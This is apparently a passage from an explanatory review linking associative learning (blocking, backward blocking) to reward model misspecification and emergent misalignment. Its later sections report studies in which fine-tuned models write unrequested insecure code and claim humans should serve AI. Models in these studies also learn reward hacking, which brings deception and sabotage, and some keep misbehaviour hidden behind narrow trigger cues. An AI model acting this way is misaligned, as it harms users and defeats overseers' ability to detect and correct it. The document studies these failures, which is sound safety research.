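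Blocking counts against the simplest kind of covariational learner, one that strengthens a feature by a fixed amount whenever it accompanies reward. Such a learner would value blue equally with or without the first stage. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, proves this for memory rules that only add up co-occurrences, and derives the size of the effect for rules that correct errors. If the first cue has been present for n rewards and each trial removes a fraction α of the error, the second cue loses a fraction

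1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

of the strength it would otherwise have gained. With α = 0.1 and n = 20, the loss is 88%. Qiao also trained simplified transformers with both kinds of memory, and only those with an error-correcting memory showed this competition between cues. Networks trained by gradient descent correct errors too, so inhibition in the maze agents is what one would expect, and it resembles the gradient starvation seen in image classifiers.

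The parallel with animals is weaker evidence for a general law of learning than it might seem. Blocking itself is disputed, since one group reported 15 failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes those failures to the group's methods. In people, blocking can also result from reasoning about causes. Boddez and colleagues report that it is stronger when participants have reason to believe that two causes together should produce a larger effect than one. Participants can then infer that the second cue does nothing, because adding it did not increase the outcome. Finding that an old feature inhibits a new one therefore does not by itself show whether a learner represents causes.

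### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young tested the model on all 298 agents. They fitted 57 shared numbers (the 55 free entries of the saliency matrix, τ, and a starting value for w) and used the model to predict each agent's choices from its training history. The table gives the average prediction error, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. For the last column, they fitted the shared numbers only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of agents with two.

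| Model | Error, all agents | Error, from one stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, without confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Giving each agent its own score for every object requires fitting 7,152 numbers directly to the agents' choices, and lowers the error for all agents to 0.092. The model closes almost four fifths of the gap between the error of random prediction and that limit. It picked the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, or 79% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which an agent reached neither object. The 79% figure is the better guide to how well the model predicts preferences between objects.

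Using only the last stage makes the predictions much worse, so the agents' goals did depend on their earlier training. Ignoring the order of the stages barely worsens the predictions in the first column, partly because order can matter only for some agents. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without a second object in the maze, 48 had goals with no feature in common and 8 had the same goal twice. With separate saliencies for each feature, the projection model predicts no effect of order for any of these 56.

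The last column gives a sharper comparison. Single-stage agents have no order of stages, so the first two models are equivalent for them and should have nearly the same fitted values. Their errors on two-stage agents therefore differ mainly because they treat order differently. The gap of 0.017 is about eight times the gap in the first column, but it is still small compared with the increase in error from leaving out the first stage.

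### What a causal learner would do in the same mazes

When every training maze contains only a red cross, a causal learner cannot tell how much the colour and the shape each contribute to the reward. It would still have to choose between a red ring and a blue cross, and if it already believed that shape matters more, it would make the same choices as the one-stage agents. The agents' preferences therefore measure their inductive bias and do not favour the covariational account over the causal one.

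A second stage, in which a blue cross earns the same reward that a red cross earned in the first, adds some evidence. A learner that reasons about causes should give more credit to the cross and little to blue, and the projection model does the same. The accounts differ over red. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) describes a learner that tracks its uncertainty. After the first stage, it has learned that the values of red and cross add up to 2, but not how they divide. When the second stage raises its estimate for the cross, it lowers its estimate for red, even though no red object is present. In the worked example, with noiseless rewards and values that do not drift, this learner would end with 0.67 for red, 1.33 for cross and 0.67 for blue, whereas the projection model leaves red at 1.

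Psychologists call this later loss of credit backward blocking. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce it, because the rule never changes the strength of an absent cue, but *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* reports it in people. In *Investigating the development of causal inference*, backward blocking trials helped to distinguish children whose answers fitted causal inference from a younger group whose answers fitted association.

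The persistence of early goals does not show which kind of learner the maze agents resemble. Brown and Young compared features of the first goal with the same features in agents that had never trained on them, and the learner that tracks uncertainty would also end well above zero, at 0.67. Comparing the value of red before and after training on a cross of another colour would be a better test. The errors in the table offer some indirect evidence. A model that ignores order and reaches the target for both goals would end at the same values as the learner that tracks uncertainty (0.67, 1.33 and 0.67), and it predicted two-stage agents somewhat less well than the model that projects one stage at a time.

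The training mazes of 190 agents also contained a distractor, a second object that earned nothing. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. Unlike the mazes with a single object, these mazes provide evidence that being red is not enough. The latent policy gradients model raises the values of the goal's features and lowers those of the distractor's features, more strongly the more often the agent would choose the distractor. With equal saliencies and the same τ as before, the values settle at 1.8 for cross, 0.9 for red and −0.9 for ring. The red ring's total value is then zero, as it should be, but red by itself still has almost the same value as it had without the distractor.

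So the model predicts that this agent would choose a red diamond over a blue one. A causal learner would have less reason to, because it has seen a red object that earned no reward. When Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents trained without distractors, its error on agents trained with them was 0.154, close to its error when fitted to all the agents. That is evidence for the covariational account in a setting where the training data contain more information about what earns the reward. But that error covers every kind of distractor, and only distractors that share one feature with the goal help to separate colour from shape.

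### One network, one seed and a known list of features

Brown and Young trained all the agents with the same architecture and algorithm, but used only one random seed for each, and seeds can matter a great deal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who had retrained agents in the yellow-line maze, also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. Only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found that image classifiers preferred shape to colour, but the strength of this preference varied greatly between otherwise identical networks with different seeds. The contrast between the red cross and the red diamond could therefore be partly luck, while the averages over many agents are more reliable.

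The agents were not fully independent either. Each one-stage agent was the starting point for eight others, so an odd first run would affect nine of the 108. Agents used to fit the model could also share a first stage with agents left out of the fitting, which may have made the model's error in predicting the left-out agents (0.153) lower than it would be for independent ones.

A more basic limit is that Brown and Young knew which features to put in the model because they had built the mazes. For the *CoinRun* agent, somebody would first have had to think of "move right" as a feature. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This assumption worked well in the mazes, and a version with combinations of features predicted slightly worse. It would not work in the game with keys and chests, where a key's value is not fixed.

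## Reward models that score length and flattery as quality

In the games and mazes, the designers could write the reward as a rule. Nobody has such a rule for what makes an answer to any given question helpful, so the developers of language models usually learn a reward from people's choices. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A network called a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The *CoinRun* agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but a language model trained with RLHF can pursue its reward perfectly and still do the wrong thing, because the reward model itself relies on a correlate of quality.

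### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to lower the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded choices, which is ERM applied to comparisons.

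Only differences between scores matter here, so adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone fits the choices equally well. That ambiguity is harmless, because a policy also chooses only among answers to the same prompt. Correlated features create a worse one. Suppose that in every recorded pair, the more accurate answer is also the longer one, by one unit on each scale. Three different reward functions then predict the same choices:

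| Reward function | Preference for accurate and long over inaccurate and short | Preference for accurate and short over inaccurate and long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × accuracy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy + length | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 × length | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If a feature always coincided with quality in the training data, even unlimited data of that kind would not let a reward model distinguish the two. Real correlations are weaker, but there are many of them. The best known involve length and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

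Training a policy against a reward model also tests the reward model harder than new data of the same kind would. Longer answers in the recorded data tend to be more thorough, but a policy in training can add length without thoroughness, which makes length a less reliable sign of quality. The policy can do this without reasoning about its grader, though some language models do reason about theirs.

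### A robot arm that learned to spin

An early systematic study of this problem used simulated robots. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave a jointed arm the task of moving its tip to a target. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used. They generated a variety of runs by adding noise to an expert's actions, used the true reward to decide which run was better in each of 52,326 pairs, and trained a reward model on the results. It picked the better run in 96.6% of new pairs. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

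| | Policy trained on the learned reward | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| True reward | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Success rate | 10% | 83% |

The first policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. It earned a high learned reward, so reinforcement learning had worked and the fault was in the reward model. The reward model's inputs included joint speed, which had no effect on the true reward. But in the training runs, states with high reward had slightly higher speeds, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. That weight hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the policy could raise the speed far beyond anything in the training data. When Tien and colleagues removed all the irrelevant inputs, the arm's performance improved drastically, while the reward model's test accuracy improved only a little.

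Removing irrelevant inputs does not always help. In another task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth, and nearly all the training runs approached from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The spoon's position is a cause of success, but, as with the surplus keys in the game with chests, the model had learned an effect that held only in the training data.

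Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to isolate this kind of error. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water is a sign of arrival, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. Their method lets the learner choose the comparisons between runs that would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In the simplest version, the average return rose from 12.9 to 18.1, mainly because fewer reward models settled on the misleading feature. Each method was tested five times, so this is only modest evidence that theirs works better.

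### What the comparisons need to contain

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats a comparison like a medical trial. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. A useful reward model has to predict what somebody would have chosen if the answers had been different, which is a question about interventions. Recorded choices are enough to predict this under certain conditions, but two of these often fail.

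One condition is the absence of confounding, meaning that nothing unobserved influences both which texts people see and which ones they prefer. This fails when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, are more likely to ask about specialised topics and more likely to prefer technical answers. The other condition is overlap, meaning that every combination of treatments has some chance of occurring. Almost all exact texts are new, so overlap cannot hold for them, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require it only for the underlying features that influence people's choices.

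To test the effect of weak overlap, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness score and three quarters instruction-following score, and built training sets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. They trained the reward models only on the texts and the resulting preferences.

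| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test would show little difference between these models. Both features cause the preference here, so the reward models' error was in estimating how much each contributed when the two usually occurred together, not in mistaking a correlate for a cause. The problem also exists outside artificial training sets, since the two scores have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback.

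Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied confounding using conversations that Anthropic had collected from two groups of people. One group judged helpfulness and mostly wrote requests for assistance, and the other judged harmlessness and wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A later version of the data adds synthetic labels, so that every pair of responses has a preference for each objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar told their reward models which objective to apply and varied how often that objective matched the type of prompt.

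When the type of prompt fully determined the objective in training, the models did well on matching cases. On mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to a provocative prompt, accuracy fell to just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. All three designs failed in this way. All three improved once the training data included some mismatched cases, and the most accurate had a separate output for each objective and an added penalty for internal features that revealed the objective. The better design helped the model learn more from the mismatched cases but did not remove the need for them.

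### Features that flip a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines what changes inside a reward model when it makes this sort of mistake. It starts from pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and edits them, without changing their substance, until the ranking flips. Some edits paraphrase the words that most affect the score. Others add a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. In one example, a reward model preferred the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence until the date was followed by a warning that the response might be harmful or misleading.

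The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish flipped pairs from untouched ones. Using the raw internal activity of a reward model based on Llama 3.1, the classifier identified paraphrased pairs with 50.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Accuracy was 94.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

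This suggests that the edits acted through a fairly distinct set of features, although the classifier may have partly detected the rewording itself, since its other examples were unedited. Adjusting the score based on these features restored the correct ranking for 81.3% of pairs with added sentences, but only 20.5% of paraphrased pairs. The experiments did not test length or flattery, so they don't show whether a reward model encodes those two biases together.

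### A reward model divided in two

One proposed remedy is to separate the causes of a preference from everything else inside the reward model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, do this with a model called CausalRM. An encoder turns the network's internal summary of a prompt and answer into two lists of numbers, a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part determines the score. Training lowers the sum of

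- the usual loss on preferences, computed from the causal part
- a cost for the amount of information in each part
- the error in reconstructing the original summary from both parts together

while a separate network, the adversary, tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail. The aim is a score that satisfies an invariance condition, which is that the reward is independent of the non-causal factors.

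Yang and colleagues tested this condition for length by sorting the preferred answers to mathematical problems into bins by length and averaging the reward in each bin. The averages for CausalRM had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer answers. This comparison is observational. Longer solutions may belong to harder problems, so a flat average does not establish how lengthening an answer and changing nothing else would affect its reward.

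Their other experiment is closer to an intervention. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in training and 20% of the rejected ones, as a stand-in for sycophancy. If they added it to each answer independently, exactly one answer had the phrase in 68% of pairs, and that answer was the preferred one in 94% of those pairs. In the test data, 30% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected answers had the phrase, so it no longer helped predict which answer was preferred.

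| Reward model | Accuracy after training with the phrase | Change from training without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| Limit on information only (InfoRM) | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

The standard model's score is slightly worse than expected if the phrase alone decided every pair in which only one answer had it. A polite opening is very different from real flattery, but the test shows that CausalRM depends much less on this correlate than the standard model does.

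It is less clear that CausalRM succeeds by finding causes. In the altered training data, the phrase predicts preferences very well, and nothing in the training objective marks it as non-causal. The adversary removes predictive information from the non-causal part, which should, if anything, push the phrase into the part that determines the score. Invariant risk minimisation compares environments, but CausalRM has only one. InfoRM, which limits information without dividing it into two parts, avoided most of the damage, so much of CausalRM's robustness may come from the same limit.

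In the same study, a reward model's accuracy did not reliably predict the performance of a policy trained with it. On mathematical datasets that were not part of training, the standard reward model ranked 83.0% of pairs correctly and InfoRM 82.5%. When Yang and colleagues trained a policy with each, the standard reward model's policy solved 83.1% of the problems and InfoRM's solved 49.9%. CausalRM was the best on both measures, ranking 85.6% of pairs correctly and producing a policy that solved 89.6% of the problems.

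### What happened when researchers penalised length

Rewarding length directly can make a model much less accurate. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with a hand-written reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. Its answers grew until they reached the length limit, which usually cut off the final "yes" or "no". Overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, although the model was right in about two thirds of the few cases it answered.

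The obvious remedy for a reward model that favours length is to subtract points for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else such a correction changes. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a widely used reward model, replacing the reward with

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

A token is a word or part of a word, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They trained four copies at each setting, λ = 0, 4 and 8.

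| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty had its intended effect on length, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only MMLU and length would have missed the problem.

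Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts optimisation pressure onto another feature correlated with it. Their explanation is that hedging takes up words and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment does not isolate the effect of those higher scores. A length penalty rewards a model for dropping hedges even if the reward model does not score confident answers higher, and shorter answers may also leave less room for working out a fact. Under any of these explanations, length was connected to something that mattered, and the penalty did not account for the connection.

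### Two correlated features

The effect depends on how features vary together in the policy's own answers. During RLHF, developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best policy is

P(answer) ∝ P(answer under the reference policy) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed across the reference policy's answers, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. Suppose also that their correlation is −0.5, because hedges make answers longer, that the reward model adds 1 point per unit of length and 1 per unit of confidence, and that β is 1. Training then shifts the average of any feature by its covariance with the reward. Average length and average confidence therefore each rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 standard deviations.

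A developer now corrects the reward by subtracting exactly 1 point per unit of length. On any fixed set of answers, this completely removes the score's dependence on length. However, confidence now rises by 1 instead of 0.5, and length falls by 0.5. Longer answers hedged more, so rewarding length had limited the rise in confidence. If the correlation between length and confidence had been +0.5, the same correction would have reduced the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

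The same arithmetic gives the effect on what people actually want, say accuracy. Removing the reward for length changes the average of any other quantity by minus its covariance with length in the reference policy. Four reference policies are enough to produce four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
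|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Lamparth and colleagues named the outcomes. A contaminated success improves the true reward but also changes a feature that should not matter. An overcorrection lowers the true reward without changing any such feature.

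### Why an audit cannot tell the outcomes apart

Developers normally evaluate a reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. The trained policy produces a different distribution of answers, and whether the correction helped depends only on those answers. The reward model, the correction and the audit can be the same in all four rows of the table, and then the audit scores will be too.

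Lamparth and colleagues prove that, for any β, there are four reference policies that lead to the four outcomes while the audit distribution, the reward model, the correction, the features and the true reward all stay the same. No score computed from the audit distribution can therefore distinguish the four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates and measures of how much the reward depends on length, so it applies to standard benchmarks such as RewardBench.

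The theorem implies only that audits offer no guarantee, not that they always mislead. In the worked example, an evaluator could predict the outcome by measuring the correlations in the reference policy's own answers. But benchmarks usually contain other models' answers, and strong optimisation can lead a policy to answers that the reference policy almost never gives, so a sample from the reference policy would contain little evidence about them.

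Scale also matters. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β. Two reward models with the same ranking accuracy can therefore produce different policies, and correcting for length usually changes the scale of the scores.

A companion theorem describes an evaluation that does work. It compares policies trained on the original and corrected rewards, and measures the change in true reward and in every other feature that should not matter. The proof is short because those changes define the outcomes. The evaluation is demanding because someone has to measure the true reward, or a good substitute such as factual accuracy, on the new policies' answers. It also covers only the features the evaluator has listed.

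For practical use, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run or best-of-N, which takes less compute and works by generating several answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. They advise repeating the evaluation with at least two reference policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported all of it. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although in two of those the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the method. Another 12 reported an improvement in the trained policy but did not track the other features, so their results don't show whether those features also changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the true reward of a trained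 policy. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, which changed in the length-penalty experiment.

One of the re-evaluations shows that an audit can miss length bias if it pools answers to different prompts. The method under test estimates and subtracts the overall trend between length and reward. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between the two from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of prompts. That figure is pooled across prompts, but best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On a set of mathematical problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the accuracy of one model's chosen answers fell by 3.6 points.

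Length is also connected to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore encourage flattery, since disagreeing with somebody tends to take more words. When they trained with such a penalty, however, tests of sycophancy showed no significant change. Penalising one of two correlated features can push a model towards the other, but the correlation alone does not show that it will.

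### From one set of preferences to another

Even without a policy to exploit it, a reward model can fail when the comparisons come from somewhere else. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The table gives the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the original labels of each helpfulness dataset:

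| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Reward models carry over only partly to new datasets. Across both kinds of preference and two families of models, training on another dataset instead of the target one lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points. The largest drop in the table was 11.6 points, for the model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. CausalRM also did worse on new data, ranking 72.3% of pairs correctly on test data from its own dialogue dataset and 62.3% on four others, compared with 70.6% and 59.7% for the standard model.

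Le and colleagues focused mainly on reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. Their remedy keeps the network's internal activity close to what it was before this training, and it cut the additional loss due to the weaker labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. It does not remove the 5.2-point loss that occurs even with the original labels.

Differences in how well length predicts preference cannot easily explain the losses in the table, because the preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in all three helpfulness datasets. In RAIL, a harmlessness dataset, the preferred answer is longer in only 34% of pairs. A reward model that learned from Anthropic Helpful to treat length as a general sign of quality would therefore be wrong more often than right on RAIL, but Le and colleagues did not test that transfer.

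The datasets also differ in their prompts, answer styles and judges. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4, and Anthropic's from people. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect these differences rather than reliance on spurious features. A gull is a waterbird against any background, but two groups of judges can disagree about which answer is more helpful, and a reward model that receives no information about the judge cannot match both.

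## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour in unrelated contexts

A reward model trained on one set of preferences carries over only partly to another. But training a language model on one narrow kind of bad answer can affect it more widely than its developers expect, changing its answers on unrelated subjects.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws, without being asked to and without mentioning them. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned (harmful, deceptive or hostile) answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Its answers included violent advice and claims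 that humans should be subservient to AI. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

The 20% rate comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

### The same code, requested for teaching

Betley and colleagues also trained two control groups of models, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code. For the second group, the user in each training example asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as a lesson on security. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

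The second control is more informative because the code was the same and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. If the effect spread simply because insecure code appears near other bad behaviour in the model's earlier training text, both groups should have changed. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching request explains the code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

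Suppose that 1% of authors are malicious and the rest are ordinary. Without being asked, malicious authors write flawed code 90% of the time and ordinary authors 1% of the time. After one flawed program,

P(malicious | flawed code) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

If the user asked for the flaws and both kinds of author comply 90% of the time, the probability stays at 0.01.

Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation, but it can have a similar effect. If a model's output is a mixture of characters, and w is the weight of one of them, a training step pushes that character's weight up or down in proportion to

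P(character | example) − w

This is 0.47 for the malicious character in the first case and zero in the second. A network trained only to fit its data can therefore change as if it had inferred who wrote the data, provided that earlier training left it with something like a set of possible characters.

Later results cast some doubt on the control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a similar note about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. With the note, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching version reached only 0.3%.

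When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the order was reversed. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on unrequested insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after the teaching version. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, which pushed the model towards misaligned answers harder when the code was unrequested, but only by about 7% of the push that both versions shared. The apparent reason for the code seems to matter, but how much depends on the model.

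### From exploited rewards to sabotage

Insecure code is an artificial training set, but models can also learn bad behaviour in ordinary reinforcement learning. If a programming task rewards code for passing tests, a model may learn to fool the tests instead of solving the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examines what else changes when a model learns to do this. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned the tricks and also became more prone to deception and sabotage, which the training had not taught.

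Dubiński and colleagues report that RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

According to the headline of The Decoder's article, prompts that strictly forbade reward hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. This fits the idea that training shifts a model towards the character that best explains its behaviour, since cheating despite an explicit ban is stronger evidence of bad character than cheating without one.

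### Inoculation prompting

Permitting an unwanted trait might reduce its spread if prohibiting it makes the spread worse. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, they added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for the trait, and they left it out when they evaluated the model.

In the simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes in art and music, so even harmless answers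 can cause emergent misalignment.

The effect depended on what the instruction said. A prompt describing a model whose code often has subtle errors also worked, but a closely matched prompt that did not mention errors did not.

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) states the idea formally for training on feedback that rewards an unwanted trait. With the instruction in place, the reward that the model still has to account for is

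remaining reward = observed reward − β × log[ P(answer | instruction) / P(answer | no instruction) ]

where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose that β is 1 and that the feedback would raise an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, which takes a reward of log(90), or about 4.5. If the instruction alone already raises the probability to 0.5, it accounts for log(50), or 3.9, and only 0.6 remains.

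MacDiarmid and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning runs, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

### Competition between the instruction and the trait

Statisticians call this pattern "explaining away", because once one cause accounts for an observation, there is less reason to believe in another. Blocking is a close parallel in associative learning. *PALMS* (2026) notes that under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, blocking results from cues competing over a shared prediction error.

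We can apply the rule here by treating the model's general disposition as a cue that is present in every context, and the added instruction as a second, equally salient cue. Training raises their total strength to 1. The table gives the strength of the general disposition after training, when the instruction is absent. In the last column, each training example has a differently worded instruction, so no single wording appears often enough to gain strength.

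| Instruction during training | Its strength before training | Disposition, one fixed wording | Disposition, thousands of wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0 | 0.5 | about 1.0 |
| Request for the trait | 0.8 | 0.1 | about 0.2 |

The irrelevant sentence gets half the credit simply because it is present. A request for the trait gets most of the credit because it was already effective before training. In both cases, the total is 1 again if the fixed wording returns at test time.

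Several findings match this arithmetic. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites work by Wichers and colleagues, who found that instructions that elicited the trait more strongly before training also inoculated better. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Bejjani found that the best inoculation prompts for a small Llama model also became the strongest triggers when they were used again at test time.

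Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested irrelevant and reworded prompts. Irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus or a description of a perfume designer, sometimes also suppressed a trait. In the insecure-code experiment, using many wordings of the inoculation prompt eliminated its benefit. If the instruction worked only by explaining the behaviour, a reworded version should have worked about as well. In another experiment, which trained models to answer playfully in French, rewording the prompt kept most of the protection against playfulness.

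So inoculation seems to combine two effects, in proportions that vary with the setting. If the instruction strongly elicits the trait, the model has less to learn from training. When the instruction elicits it only weakly, most of the benefit may come from the model tying the trait to a fixed phrase. Emergent misalignment may often fall into the second case, since *Inoculation Adapters* found that its prompts frequently failed to elicit misaligned answers before training. However, Riché and nielsrolf used relatively weak models and one random seed per condition, and irrelevant sentences failed to suppress traits in some experiments.

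### Remedies that leave a trigger

A model still has a trait even if it shows that trait only in response to a particular phrase. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such traits after three common remedies: mixing the bad examples with ordinary ones, training on ordinary examples afterwards, and giving the bad behaviour an acceptable reason. Each remedy made the model look safe or much safer on standard questions. The researchers then added cues that resembled the training data.

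| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | Request to answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats (GPT-4o) | Same | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Note about a class | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Answers based on Hitler's life, with inoculation (GPT-4.1) | Inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

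The misbehaviour now returned only in a narrow context, but it was as varied as before, even though the questions had nothing to do with code or teaching. By this measure, later training on ordinary chat worked far better than mixing, though the rate did not fall quite to zero.

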